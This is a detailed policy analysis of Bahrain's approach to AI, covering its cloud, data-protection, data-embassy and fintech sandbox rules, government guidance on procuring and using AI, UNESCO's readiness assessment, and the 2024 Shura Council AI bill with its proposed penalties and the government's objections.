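# Bahrain's AI policy: the draft AI law, government guidance, cloud and finance rules, and agreements with the United States

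## Cloud, data and financial-technology rules from 2017

Bahrain is an island kingdom in the Gulf with about 1.6 million people, more than half of them foreign nationals. Its economy, worth nearly 50 billion US dollars a year, is the smallest among the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC). Bahrain has less oil than most of its neighbours and has been a regional banking centre since the 1970s. Its policy on artificial intelligence (AI) grew out of the rules on cloud computing, personal data and financial technology that it adopted from 2017. Members of parliament have pressed for a general AI law since 2024, but there is no sign that one is in force.

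Parliament has two chambers of forty members each. The King appoints the Shura Council, the upper chamber, and voters elect the Council of Representatives. Members of either chamber can propose a law. If their chamber approves the proposal, it goes to the government, which drafts a bill and sends it to parliament. A bill becomes law only after both chambers approve it and the King ratifies it. These steps are listed in the opening lines of statutes, as in the electronic commerce text that RegAlert reproduces. Writers on Bahrain often leave out a stage. Al-Khalifa, in *FALQs*, a post for the US Law Library of Congress, describes the AI text that the Shura Council approved in April 2024 as an enacted law, but then reports that it went to the government for drafting. Between parliamentary sessions, the King may also issue a decree-law, which takes effect at once but which the chambers must afterwards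 confirm.

The two most important public bodies here are the Information and eGovernment Authority (iGA) and the Central Bank of Bahrain (CBB). The iGA runs digital government and, since a royal decree of October 2023, has had a directorate for innovation and advanced technologies, including AI. The CBB is the financial sector's only regulator, so it regulates banks, insurers and payments start-ups.

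### The cloud-first policy

Cloud computing means renting processing power and storage over a network instead of buying and running one's own machines. iGA's *Cloud First Policy*, dated 24 April 2017, made cloud computing the default for government bodies. This is an administrative policy, not a statute, and it places no duty on private companies.

The policy's opening statement commits agencies only to evaluate cloud services whenever they buy information technology, but its operational part requires them to use cloud services for new systems and for replacements of old ones. An agency is exempt if an alternative meets its special needs, costs less over the life of the system and is at least as secure. Read literally, this means an agency with an unusual need would still have to choose the cloud if the alternative saved no money. The drafters may not have intended this, and the policy does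 allow deviations, which a governance committee reviews and the Supreme Council for Information and Communication Technology approves.

Providers must meet international security standards such as ISO 27001, and each agency classifies its data to decide how much protection it needs. The provider secures the cloud, the state's information-security body defines the controls that apply inside it, and the agency keeps ownership of its data. The policy also discourages rules that would confine data to Bahrain, on the ground that such limits undermine the savings and security of shared infrastructure. In 2017, none of the large American providers had yet opened a cloud region in the Gulf, so a ban on storing data abroad would have left agencies with few cloud services to buy.

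Evidence of results comes mostly from officials. The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain government successfully adopts Cloud First Policy* reports that a small digital archiving project at the justice ministry cut its costs by about 56 per cent, or BD82,560 (some 219,000 dollars). When iGA presented its experience to a Kuwaiti delegation in July 2024, it cited eight new government entities set up in the cloud environment. Neither figure measures the government's total savings.

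### The Personal Data Protection Law

Law 30 of 2018, the Personal Data Protection Law, applies to private organisations. The government introduced it in July 2018 to bring Bahrain closer to international practice (Mogielnicki, 2020), and it took effect in August 2019. An organisation must have a person's consent to process their data, or another ground that the law recognises, such as performing a contract or meeting a legal duty. The law also applies to organisations outside Bahrain that process data with equipment inside the country, which matters for foreign users of Bahraini data centres.

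Its provision on automated decisions is the part closest to AI. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that assess a person's performance at work, financial standing, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. A person subject to such a decision may ask the organisation to reconsider it by a method that is not purely automatic. For example, a loan applicant can ask for reconsideration if a lender's software refuses the loan with no employee involved. If a loan officer reads the software's score and then signs the refusal, the lender can argue that the decision was not "solely" automated, and the right may not apply. The lender may keep using the software for everyone who does not object, because the provision does not ban automated decisions.

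An organisation may transfer personal data from Bahrain to countries that the data protection authority has listed as offering adequate protection. A 2022 order named more than eighty. For transfers to other countries, the organisation needs the authority's permission or one of the law's exceptions, such as the person's consent or the performance of a contract with that person. A Bahraini company that sends customer records to an AI service hosted overseas therefore has to know where the provider's servers are.

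Baker McKenzie's *Key Data & Cybersecurity Laws*, last reviewed on 31 December 2024, expected no imminent amendments to the data law or the core cybersecurity statutes.

### Foreign law in Bahraini data centres

The data law's reach was a problem because Bahrain wanted to sell data storage to foreigners. A company that stored its records in Bahrain would subject them to Bahraini courts, prosecutors and data rules. Decree-Law 56 of 2018, which the King issued on 28 November 2018, addresses this by leaving certain foreign data under the law of its owner's home country.

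Such an arrangement is often called a data embassy. Estonia developed the idea after cyberattacks on its public networks. Al Tamimi's *Diplomatic Immunity for Data* explains that Estonia keeps copies of state data and systems in a data centre owned by the government of Luxembourg, and treats the servers there like an embassy. Bahrain's version also extends to private companies and commercial data centres. Its protection is more limited, however, because the law covers the content that a customer stores but gives no special status to the building or the machines.

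The law is short, with six sections, and the definitions do much of the work. In the English translation, Bahrain's Ministry of Legal Affairs' *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018), a customer is a "foreign party" with a cloud contract, and a foreign party is an entity that exists under the law of a foreign state. Companies, public bodies and governments can all qualify. A private individual who rents storage does not appear to, though the law does cover data that a qualifying customer's own users upload, along with any results they compute from it. (The Arabic text is the official one.)

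Under section 4, the law applies only if the Cabinet has also designated both the foreign state and the data centre by regulations published in the Official Gazette.

Where the law does apply, section 3 places the content under the exclusive jurisdiction of the courts and public authorities of the state where the customer is "domiciled, constituted or established", and under that state's laws. Those authorities may order the provider or the customer to give access to the content, disclose it or preserve it. A company can be constituted in one designated state and domiciled in another, and the law has no rule for choosing between them.

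Bahrain keeps several things:

- The provider must inform the Attorney General in writing of any foreign order, as soon as practicable, and hand over a copy. This is a duty to notify; the provider does not have to wait for consent.
- If a foreign court or authority asks for help, a Bahraini judge or the Attorney General must order enforcement, but only of an order that is final and open to no further appeal, and only within the powers that Bahrain's 2014 law on information technology crimes gives them.
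- The Cabinet can withdraw a designation. The protection then continues for 120 calendar days, which gives customers about four months to move their data.

Suppose a Kuwaiti retailer stores its payroll records in a data centre in Bahrain, and the Cabinet has designated both Kuwait and the data centre. A Kuwaiti court hearing a wage dispute could order the cloud provider to disclose the records. The provider would send a copy of the order to Bahrain's Attorney General and comply. If it refused, the court could ask Bahrain to enforce the order, but only after appeals in Kuwait were exhausted. A Bahraini prosecutor who wanted the records for an investigation would have no direct claim to them and would presumably have to seek Kuwait's help. No actual designation of Kuwait has come to light. *Bahrain & Kuwait Sign MOU for Collaboration in Cloud Computing* (iGA, 2018) records that iGA signed a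 memorandum on cloud computing with Kuwait's communications regulator in October 2018, before the decree-law existed.

If Kuwait is not designated, the payroll data stays under ordinary Bahraini law. The same is true if the retailer's Bahraini subsidiary signs the cloud contract in its own name, because the customer is then not a foreign party.

The law sets no penalty for a provider that hands data to the wrong authority, or for an official who asks for it. It also lists no grounds on which a Bahraini judge may refuse a foreign request, such as a threat to a person's basic rights. But the same home authorities could have accessed the content if the customer had never sent it abroad, so the customer is no worse off in that respect.

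Parliament approved the law later. Lexis' *Bahrain* (2019) reported in May 2019 that the Shura Council had given its approval, and said the law was aimed at international cloud providers interested in setting up in the kingdom.

Bahrain has since announced grants of "data sovereignty" one country at a time, usually during a state visit. The Daily Tribune's *Saudi Arabia given sovereignty over subscriber data, partnership in cargo centre* describes a grant covering the data of Saudi companies, and the same newspaper's *Bahrain grants Brunei data sovereignty, signs six deals* describes a similar one for Brunei. iGA's *Italian Republic Granted Sovereignty Over Data in Bahrain-based Cloud Computing Centers* (2025) reports a grant to Italy in January 2025, during a visit by its prime minister, and TradeArabia's *Malaysia granted sovereignty over Bahrain cloud subscriber data* reports one to Malaysia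 later that year. The two most recent grants are to Cyprus and Bermuda. iGA's *Bahrain and Cyprus sign Data Sovereignty initiative to strengthen cooperation* (2026) gives the terms of the Cyprus grant, made through a memorandum that the foreign ministers signed in January 2026, and iGA's *In line with the Visit of the Prime Minister of Bermuda* (2026) announced the Bermuda grant on 2 February.

The decree-law requires the Cabinet to designate a country by a regulation in the Official Gazette, so an announcement is not enough. A company from any of these countries would want to see that regulation, and the one naming its data centre, before relying on the protection. Public statements tend to omit this requirement. Arab News' *Bahrain still the only country with a ‘Data Embassy’ law* (2026) reports that the finance minister, Sheikh Salman bin Khalifa Al-Khalifa, told the World Economic Forum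 in January 2026 that a German company's data in Bahrain is subject to German law and that others can reach it only through a German court order. His description applies only if the Cabinet has designated Germany, which is not among the countries above. It also overstates the protection, because the law lets the home country's public authorities, as well as its courts, issue orders.

### The Amazon cloud region

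Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, opened its first Middle East region in Bahrain in July 2019, eight months after the decree-law. A cloud region is a cluster of data centres in one area. Bahrain's has three availability zones, which are separate sites built so that one can fail without stopping the others. Mohammed Ali Al Qaed, the head of iGA, credits the country's infrastructure and legislation with attracting AWS, according to The Daily Tribune. His explanation is plausible, but he is not a neutral judge because he is responsible for those policies.

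Once the AWS region opened, government agencies under the earlier cloud-first policy could buy from a large provider without sending data abroad. For foreign customers, when the Cabinet designates one of a provider's data centres in Bahrain, section 4 of the decree-law extends the designation to all of them, so a designation would cover all three AWS zones.

Zones close together protect better against a fire or power failure than against an attack on the whole country, and the 2026 war with Iran damaged the AWS region. The cloud-first policy already advised agencies to keep back-ups in a second location, spread over two regions. AWS is still part of the government's arrangements. Telecompaper's *Bahrain's iGA renews partnership with Computer World to strengthen cloud services* reports that in October 2026 iGA renewed its agreement with the local company, an approved AWS partner for the public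 sector.

### The central bank's sandbox

Financial firms face a separate layer of rules. A start-up that wants to hold customers' money or move it between accounts normally needs a licence from the Central Bank of Bahrain (CBB) before it serves anyone, but it may struggle to show that a new service is safe without having run it. In June 2017 the CBB opened a regulatory sandbox, which is meant to solve this problem by letting firms test new services on limited terms under its supervision. The government later suggested a sandbox for AI as well.

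Bahrain EDB (2017), the state's investment promotion board, announced that existing CBB licensees and other firms, local or foreign, could apply to the CBB's regulatory sandbox. Mondaq's *Central Bank of Bahrain CBB Launch Regulatory Sandbox for Fintech Firms* lists the main entry conditions. An applicant had to show evidence that its product was truly innovative or significantly different from what the Bahraini market already offered, and that customers would benefit directly or indirectly. The test could last nine months, and the CBB could add three more at its discretion. Customers had to be volunteers, and the CBB could cap their number and the amounts of money involved.

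The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Proposed Regulatory Sandbox Framework* (2017), the consultation paper that preceded the sandbox's launch, set an entry fee of BD100 (about 265 dollars) and provided for a liaison officer and reporting suited to each firm. The bank would relax particular requirements case by case but keep its standards on consumer protection and cybersecurity. Firms therefore enter the sandbox with negotiated obligations, which may differ from one firm to another.

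In December 2021 the Central Bank of Bahrain (2021) announced a revised framework with changed eligibility criteria and a more phased process, so the original 2017 conditions may not all hold for a firm applying today.

A firm that completes sandbox testing must still obtain the usual authorisation for its activity if it wants to keep operating, as the cryptocurrency exchange Rain did in 2019. The 2021 announcement mentions only "a number of companies" that completed testing. It does not give the number of firms admitted, rejected or licensed, and without those figures it is not possible to judge whether most firms go on to enter the market or stop after the pilot.

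Even less is documented about AI in the sandbox. iGA's *UNESCO's Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Methodology Report* (2025), a review of Bahrain's preparedness for AI that iGA carried out with UNESCO, credits the sandbox with allowing experiments with AI-enabled financial services. No reliable source documents an AI firm entering the sandbox, testing there and leaving with a licence.

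### What banks that use AI must do

The Central Bank of Bahrain (CBB) does not appear to have issued a general rule on AI. It normally publishes draft rules for comment, and its list of consultations, which runs from 2012 to a paper that closed in June 2026, contains none on AI. Recent entries cover stablecoins, "buy now, pay later" credit, payment services and initial capital. The absence of an AI consultation is good evidence but not proof, because the CBB can also instruct banks by circular.

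The nearest thing to an exception is a narrow set of rules the CBB issued in 2019 on digital financial advice, often called robo-advice, in which software recommends investments with little or no human involvement. The rules apply to the service, whatever technology it uses. They don't cover a bank's use of AI to detect fraud or screen loan applicants, because neither is investment advice.

For most uses, a bank therefore has to work from general rules. If it rents a credit-scoring model that an outside company runs in the cloud, the rules on outsourcing apply. The CBB consulted on those rules in 2022. In 2021 it had consulted on a separate section for cloud outsourcing, with control guidelines for both conventional and Islamic banks. Cybersecurity requirements affect how the bank protects the system and its data; the CBB consulted on these in 2020, 2022 and around the turn of 2024. The rulebook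 also has a section on the CBB's prior approval of new or expanded products, which may apply if the model supports a new kind of loan. An applicant whom the model rejects without human involvement can invoke the Personal Data Protection Law.

Most of these rules concern who runs the system and how secure it is. They leave the model's accuracy, and whether it treats one group of applicants worse than another, to the bank's general duty to manage its risks and to any questions its supervisors ask. A regulator may prefer this approach because rules written for one generation of models can quickly become outdated, but it gives banks less guidance on what evidence to keep.

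Mumtalakat, Bahrain's sovereign wealth fund, and a company called ARP Group plan to open a wholesale bank that they describe as AI-native. It would serve financial institutions and businesses that trade across borders. As of 1 November 2026, the bank had approval in principle but still needed final authorisation from the CBB before it could begin regulated business, according to EconoTimes' *Bahrain Fund, ARP Plan AI-Native Wholesale Bank With In-Principle Approval*.

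## Guidance on how government buys and uses AI, 2019 to 2026

The cloud-first policy governs where government bodies run their software. Guidance on AI began in 2019 and first covered how ministries buy it. All of this guidance is administrative direction to officials, not statute.

### The World Economic Forum pilot

In July 2019 Bahrain agreed to test the World Economic Forum's guidelines for how governments buy AI. According to Bahrain EDB's *Bahrain and UK first in the world to pilot new artificial intelligence* (2019), the British government helped to design the guidelines as well as test them, while Bahrain joined to test them and give feedback. The Forum had started the project because public bodies were often wary of AI and lacked the knowledge to introduce it successfully.

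Officials, entrepreneurs and outside experts met in Manama, the capital, from 5 to 7 November 2019. They commented on the World Economic Forum's *Guidelines for AI Procurement* (2019) and drew up a roadmap for the government, according to Bahrain EDB's *Bahrain Readies for $320BN Middle East AI Boom with WEF Future Tech*. The guidelines had already come out in September, so the comments could only inform later versions and Bahrain's own guideline.

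Under the guidelines, a buyer first decides whether AI suits the problem. If it does, the tender should describe the problem and let bidders choose the technology, according to a summary by getAbstract, a service that condenses books and reports. For example, a ministry with a backlog of permit applications would ask for a way to clear it, so a firm with a simple rules-based program could compete with one selling machine learning.

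A World Economic Forum workbook adds questions for the buyer to answer, including whether staff know enough to define and assess good performance, whether the data is of good quality, and whether the supplier may add outside information to it. It recommends extra controls in fields that attract close public scrutiny or frequent lawsuits, such as health, social assistance, and permit and licence decisions.

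The World Economic Forum also argues for the guidelines on the grounds that government purchasing strongly influences young markets, so conditions in public contracts can set a baseline while the industry debates its own standards. This argument is less persuasive for Bahrain than for Britain, because a large foreign supplier has little reason to redesign a product for a small customer.

### Bahrain's procurement guideline

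Bahrain published guidelines for public purchases of AI in 2020, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on Bahrain's National Portal, the government's main website. A separate listing on the portal, *Artificial intelligence*, describes a 20-page guideline that Bahrain developed with the Forum to regulate government purchases.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, summarises the guideline's requirements in its assessment of Bahrain's readiness for AI (2025). The system must meet legal and ethical standards. The buyer must assess the risks of each supplier and its technology, compare suppliers on ethics as well as technical ability, and get approval before the purchase. Regular reviews must then check that the system in use still meets the standards. UNESCO does not name the approving body, give a pass mark or state how often reviews take place, and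 these details would largely determine how strict the guideline is.

No report on the results of Bahrain's pilot has been found. *Tenders*, on Bahrain's National Portal, mentions the pilot but gives no findings. In Brazil, two pilots in 2021, with São Paulo's metro and a university hospital, led to a published report, which the World Economic Forum's *Pilot* page on Brazil introduces. The report identified the maturity of local governance and the skills of staff as obstacles to using the guidelines in other countries. Bahrain may have met the same obstacles, but without a comparable report, nobody outside government can tell how many purchases followed the guideline or whether it changed any of them.

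### The AI committee and the innovation directorate

An AI committee began work at iGA on 29 March 2023. It worked with public bodies and small and medium-sized firms to examine the benefits, risks and ethical problems of 177 possible uses of AI. According to UNESCO, the committee saw the most promise in eight areas: health, education, energy and infrastructure, law and security, smart cities, safety at work, marketing and the media, and services for young people and sport. The list covers so much of what a government does that it gives ministries little help in deciding where to start. UNESCO does not say how many of the 177 uses went into service.

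The committee sent its recommendations to iGA, which gained a directorate for innovation and advanced technologies that October. The directorate leads AI adoption across government, helps shape the policies governing it, and trains public employees. iGA also runs an Innovation Hub, where ministries build simplified prototypes and test them with users before developing them further.

Some of the government's AI systems are already in use. One analyses satellite images to find building violations, and another monitors every palm tree in the country to help estimate food production.

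iGA's AI Talent Program, which started in June 2025, takes about 14 university students at a time for six months. They design and prototype systems for government problems, supervised by the directorate's experts. Tamkeen, the state labour fund, aims to train 50,000 Bahrainis in AI by 2030, more than one citizen in sixteen. Its courses are meant to range from basic AI literacy to specialist certificates.

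### The General Policy for the Use of AI

The General Policy for the Use of Artificial Intelligence has an approval date of 20 May 2025. iGA's *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025) announced it on 27 July as the National Policy for the Use of Artificial Intelligence. iGA acted on directives from the interior minister, Sheikh Rashid bin Abdullah Al Khalifa, who chairs the ministerial committee for information and communication technology.

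The policy binds only government entities, though private companies may choose to follow it. Official descriptions do not always make this clear. Bahrain's National Portal presents the policy as guidance for both the public and private sectors, and iGA includes academics and users of digital services in the policy's intended audience. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) describes it as a set of internal government principles that allocates responsibilities among public bodies. It adds that, in practice, AI oversight usually runs through existing governance structures, without a dedicated AI committee.

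The policy's four pillars are legal compliance, the use and adoption of AI, public education and awareness, and local and international cooperation. Legal compliance means following existing rules, including the Personal Data Protection Law, a 2014 law on state information and documents, and the government's open data policy.

There are eleven principles, which the portal explains in a line or two each. They fall into four groups:

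- Human oversight and accountability keep people in charge. Human judgement stays central, and those who develop or use a system take responsibility for their legal and ethical obligations.
- Justice and non-discrimination, privacy, and inclusion protect the people a system affects.
- Safety, transparency and integrity concern the system itself. It should be secure, its results should be understandable to the public, and it should not fabricate or distort facts.
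- Awareness, sustainability and international cooperation are aims for the country as a whole, and a single purchase can do little to meet them.

The policy requires government entities to coordinate with iGA on their use of AI. If a system causes harm, people are responsible, so an official cannot blame the software. Entities can seek an exemption from the policy, which states no penalties for those that ignore it.

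Compliance therefore depends on ordinary government controls, especially over spending. The ICT Governance Committee, chaired by iGA's chief executive, approves strategic technology projects and sets technical standards. At one meeting it reviewed purchase requests worth about BD3 million (roughly $8 million), according to The Daily Tribune's *ICT Governance Committee Reviews BD3 Million in Government Procurement Requests*. At another, it discussed an education ministry platform that would use AI to generate exams from stored questions, as iGA's *ICT Governance Committee Reviews BHD 4 Million in Government Procurement Requests* reports. Because the committee can hold up purchases, it has some power to make ministries follow the policy, even without fines.

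### How a ministry would buy a system to sort benefit claims

A ministry might want software to sort claims for social benefits, sending simple ones for quick payment and doubtful ones to an investigator.

Under the Forum's approach, the ministry's tender would describe the delay in paying claims rather than specify a kind of AI. Social assistance is among the fields that need extra controls, so the staff would examine the data closely. If investigators had checked one district more often than others, software trained on their records could learn to flag that district's residents as suspicious.

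The Bahraini guideline would then require the ministry to assess the bidders' risks and obtain approval before buying. For a strategic project, the ICT Governance Committee would be involved. The Tender Board, which regulates public purchasing, would manage the tender from announcement to award. It opens bids in front of the bidders' representatives and shows the prices online.

The General Policy would also apply. The ministry would have to coordinate with iGA, which might know of another public body with a similar system. To satisfy the principles on oversight and transparency, an official should make the final decision on doubtful claims and be able to explain it to the claimant. People would be responsible if the software wrongly stopped a family's payments, and the ministry would be wise to decide in advance which people, because a supplier, a manager and a caseworker could each blame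 the others.

The policy gives the family no obvious way to enforce any of this. The Personal Data Protection Law includes a right to have a purely automated decision reconsidered, which might help if the law also covers the public sector, as UNESCO says it does.

The guideline also calls for reviews after the system goes into use. These matter here because a system that worked on last year's claims may make more mistakes when benefit rules or household incomes change. But if the ministry reviews its own system and does not publish the results, claimants will not know whether the error rate has risen.

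### The Gulf ethics manual

When iGA launched the policy in July 2025, it also announced that Bahrain had adopted the Guiding Manual on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Use. The GCC's ministerial committee for e-government issued the manual for all six member states, and the policy requires compliance with it. The manual's text dates from 2023, and iGA's *UNESCO Launches Global Report on Bahrain's AI Readiness* (2025) says Bahrain adopted it in 2023, but the launch announcement is the clearer record of formal adoption. Bahrain's National Portal credits Bahrain with developing the guidelines.

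Much of the manual resembles other AI ethics codes. It calls for AI that preserves human autonomy, works safely and reliably, treats people justly, and protects their privacy. It also covers the environment and human well-being.

Its appeal to religion and regional identity is more distinctive. iGA says AI must respect human dignity, Islamic principles and the national identity of the Gulf states. UNESCO's version refers to Islamic "values", and The Daily Tribune's *Ethical AI Gets Bahrain Boost* reports principles aligned with Islamic law. The wording matters in practice because an official could test a chatbot's answers against Islamic law's detailed rules on matters such as inheritance, while values are a general moral guide.

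Some of these commitments can conflict. Classical Islamic inheritance rules give a son twice a daughter's share. Software that applied those rules would follow Islamic law, but an official might also have to consider whether it met the manual's non-discrimination standard. iGA's summary does not rank the principles or explain how to settle such a conflict. The problem is unlikely to arise for most government systems, including the benefit-sorting software, for which the provisions on dignity, fairness and privacy would matter more.

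### A joint Gulf strategy

Bahrain has also taken on drafting a joint AI strategy for the GCC. The available account is an unsigned article, AI in Arabia's *Bahrain Wants to Write the GCC's AI Rulebook* (2026), so its details need some caution. It reports that Bahrain presented the idea to a GCC working group on 24 April 2025. The GCC's executive committee for e-government, meeting in Kuwait, then approved the initiative and assigned Bahrain to prepare the document.

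Three members of the Council of Representatives, Khaled Bu Onk, Ahmed Al Salloom and Hisham Al Awadhi, proposed supporting a shared Gulf approach. The chamber's financial and economic affairs committee backed the proposal unanimously, and it went to the Cabinet. In spring 2026 the joint strategy was still being drafted, and AI in Arabia expected it to reach the Cabinet later in the year.

Drafting the text gives Bahrain influence that its small economy would not otherwise bring, but not power over its neighbours. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have their own national frameworks and far larger AI investments, and the Saudi data and AI authority is pursuing its own harmonisation effort. The larger states could endorse a joint strategy and still follow their own plans where the two differ. A narrower text, such as one on common terms for public contracts, might be easier for all six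 states to use.

### UNESCO's readiness assessment

UNESCO released its assessment of Bahrain on 13 November 2025, the second for a GCC country. It uses a standard method that UNESCO designed to help governments apply its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The method reviews a country's laws, society and culture, research and education, economy, and technical infrastructure to find gaps. It does not test whether particular AI systems are safe or fair.

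The government played a large part in producing it. iGA held an internal workshop in December 2024 and one for nearly 50 government entities in January 2025. It filled in one data form, and the other entities filled in versions suited to their fields. Two surveys then asked about infrastructure, policy, training needs and ethics. iGA says private organisations also supplied data, but the workshops UNESCO describes were for government bodies. Citizens who had been subject to automated decisions have no visible role in the process.

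Many participants were new to the subject. Some ministries did not see how AI related to their work, returned their forms late or sent inconsistent data. UNESCO treats this as a finding and calls for training suited to each ministry. These problems also make the assessment less precise, because an entity that does not understand a question about AI cannot reliably report its own readiness.

The report has other signs of uneven editing. One chapter describes the General Policy as launched in July 2025, but a later one describes it as not yet published. The report also refers to "new AI legislation" after explaining that the law, which grew out of the 2024 AI proposal, was only a draft. It is most useful as a record of what the government was doing and what officials thought was missing.

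UNESCO found that government bodies needed to coordinate better and that the national framework for sharing data was moving too slowly. The framework, which the government planned to introduce in 2026, is meant to supply the common formats, security rules and permissions that a ministry needs to train a model on another ministry's records. UNESCO also called for more investment in advanced research and specialised skills. Bahrain had allocated about BD4.8 million (nearly 13 million dollars) to AI research and development between 2021 and 2025, across universities, government-funded laboratories and joint projects with companies. The report found no comprehensive figures on the gender, age or nationality of people in AI jobs, so it is difficult to check whether the policy's promise of inclusion is being met.

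UNESCO made seven recommendations. Bahrain should build the data framework, finish and adopt a national AI strategy, and widen access to science and technology education, especially for women, young people and people with disabilities. It should also run a public awareness campaign, promote AI start-ups, bring different disciplines and sectors together, and fund research on AI's social and environmental effects. The data framework and the strategy are the most pressing, since both were already under way and other projects depend on them. UNESCO wanted stronger mechanisms for transparency and accountability but did not recommend an independent body to check government AI systems.

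### The national AI strategy

Unlike the General Policy, a national strategy would set priorities and targets for the whole country. iGA brought together ministries, regulators, universities and companies on 9 and 10 September 2025 to discuss a draft strategy, and planned further consultations with sectors such as health, education, transport and industry. The draft covered data governance, digital infrastructure, skills and the ethical use of AI. UNESCO expected a final version ready for publication by December 2025.

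In June 2026, about six months after that date, officials were still speaking of developing the strategy. It was then a draft with no legal or administrative force.

Several official texts can give the opposite impression. Bahrain's National Portal calls the strategy a roadmap for priority sectors, and UNESCO's chapter on the economy describes it as though businesses could already rely on it. Bahrain's National Digital Economy Strategy, dated October 2025, is a separate document that deals with data governance and mentions AI.

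The delay affects purchasing too. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, which grew out of the same project with the Forum, lists ten considerations. The first is to place each purchase within a strategy for adopting AI. A Bahraini ministry can follow its own guideline on suppliers, risks and approvals, but it has had no finished national strategy to help it decide which systems to buy first.

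## The attempt to pass a general AI law, 2024 to 2026

Government guidance on AI binds only public bodies and sets no penalties. Since early 2024 a group in the Shura Council has pressed for a law that would also cover companies and individuals, with licences, fines and prison terms. Legislators were still debating such a law in October 2026.

### The Shura Council's proposal

Five members of the Shura Council put forward the 2024 AI proposal. Ali Al Shehabi, vice-chairman of the chamber's human rights committee, led the group, and the other four were Jamal Fakhro, Jihad Al Fadhel, Mohammed Ali Hassan and Dalal Al Zayed. According to Lexis, the chamber was about to take up the proposal in early March 2024. The legislative and legal affairs committee, which Al Zayed chaired, then carried out the main review. It consulted ministries and bodies such as iGA, the telecommunications regulator and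 Bahrain Polytechnic, and recommended approval.

The chamber approved the 38 articles on 28 April 2024. Gulf Daily News reported a unanimous vote, but The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Shura Council approves law to curb AI abuse* records one dissent, by Bassam Albinmohamed. The Tribune's account is more credible because it includes his reasons. He supported the aim but thought a country of Bahrain's size might have too little bargaining power with technology companies, and he wanted the Gulf states to act together, as the European Union does. Mariya (2024) reports in *Individuals exploiting AI technologies may face imprisonment and fines* that another member, Fatima Al Kooheji, found the consequences for minors unclear and suggested awareness campaigns before enforcement.

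The vote gave the text no legal force. It sent the proposal to the government, which had six months to draft it as a bill and refer it to parliament. Mariya and Gulf Daily News nevertheless call it a "new law". The Inter-Parliamentary Union's tracker, *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), last updated in May 2026, describes an "AI Regulation Law" but adds that the Council of Representatives, the lower chamber, is still reviewing it. Calling the text a law is wrong because the chamber had not approved it.

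### Licences, banned uses and penalties

The proposal would create an AI unit to license developers, oversee AI systems and investigate violations. Developers and users would have to report incidents and breaches to the unit, according to The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Takes Steps Towards AI Regulation with New Proposed Law*. The Cabinet would draw up a detailed AI strategy, and ministries would write rules for their own sectors.

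According to The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain lawmakers urge caution in digital playground*, the banned uses include assembling personal images in a way that harms someone's reputation, honour or dignity, and altering speeches, official statements or personal data without consent. The proposal would also bar AI from replacing people in decisions that need human judgement, and prohibit dangerous robots that nobody can control.

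Anyone harmed by AI could claim compensation, even if several people were responsible. The owner of a robot or programmed machine would have to pay for damage it caused. For example, a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot could apparently claim from the company that owned it without first finding out which programmer had made the mistake.

The AI unit could punish licence holders without going to court. It would first issue a warning, and could then impose daily fines of up to BD100, or BD200 for a further violation within three years, up to a total of BD10,000. A large company could easily afford that, so the unit's power to withdraw a licence would be the more serious threat.

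The draft law also included criminal penalties. The Daily Tribune's figures for the text as members tabled it differ from Mariya's figures for the version the chamber approved. Some of the differences may come from changes in committee and others from imprecise reporting.

| Conduct | Tabled text (The Daily Tribune) | Approved text (Mariya) |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AI without a licence | BD1,000 to BD5,000 | BD1,000 to BD10,000 |
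| Discriminating by means of AI | BD1,000 to BD5,000 | Up to BD2,000 |
| Leaving to AI a decision that needs a person | Up to BD10,000, for life-altering decisions | Up to BD1,000 |
| Using prohibited robots | Up to BD10,000, for hazardous uncontrolled robots | BD2,000 to BD5,000, for unauthorised robots |
| Violating privacy, personal freedom or social traditions | Not reported | Up to BD2,000 |
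| Manipulating speeches or official statements | BD2,000 to BD20,000, with possible jail | Up to three years in jail, BD5,000 to BD20,000, or both |
| Inciting unrest, sabotage or terrorism | Not reported | At least three years in jail |

Press reports conflict over whether three years in jail was the minimum or the maximum sentence. According to Mariya, it was the maximum for deception and the minimum for incitement. Gulf Daily News reported jail of "no less than three years" or fines of up to BD2,000, which seems to combine the penalties for two different offences. The Daily Tribune's summary of the vote, which Lexis reproduces, gives a fine "ranging from BD5,000 to BD2,000" for software that sows division, though the second figure is probably missing a zero.

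Employers would also be liable for offences by their staff, and a court could permanently close a business that repeatedly broke the law.

Several of the offences are vague. A person could be fined for using AI in a way that "undermines societal traditions", or jailed for designing technology that "promotes division among people". A cartoonist who used an image generator to mock an expensive wedding custom might have committed the first offence, and a political campaigner might have committed the second. Neither could know in advance, because much would depend on the prosecutor's view of what counts as a tradition or a division. The tabled text also required AI to respect Islamic principles, national unity, public order and morality. The press accounts mention no exception for satire, journalism or art. The criticism they report came from legislators and ministries, who were mostly concerned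 with practicality, not free expression.

### The government's objections

The government set out its objections in a letter to parliament. Darwish describes the letter in *AI Regulation Bill Faces Pushback as Bahrain Eyes Practical Alternatives* but does not date it. Together, the letter and the IPU's report of a review in the lower chamber suggest that the government drafted the bill, as it was required to, but disagreed with much of it.

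The government objected mainly that the proposal overlapped with existing laws. It cited the Personal Data Protection Law and a law on electronic communications and transactions, both from 2018, the 2014 cybercrime law and the 2001 Civil Code. Article 57 of the data law, for example, already lets people claim compensation when an organisation mishandles their data. The government preferred to amend these laws because a second set of rules could cause confusion. The overlap is a good argument against the proposal's compensation chapter, since the Civil Code covers liability more generally, but a weaker one against the other parts. None of the four laws, as the government described them, requires AI developers to hold a licence. The data law lets a person ask for reconsideration of an automated decision, but the proposal would make it an offence to leave some decisions to software at all.

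Two objections concerned definitions. The draft did not make clear whether a "processor" was a person, a machine or both. A court would need to know this to decide whom it could convict, because the reported offences apply to people who "program, process, or introduce" AI in harmful ways. The government also considered the term "user" too narrow because it left out imported devices and vehicles. The importer of a self-driving car might have no duties as a user, though the separate rule on owners would presumably still make someone pay for a crash. Lawmakers could solve both problems with better drafting, without abandoning the law.

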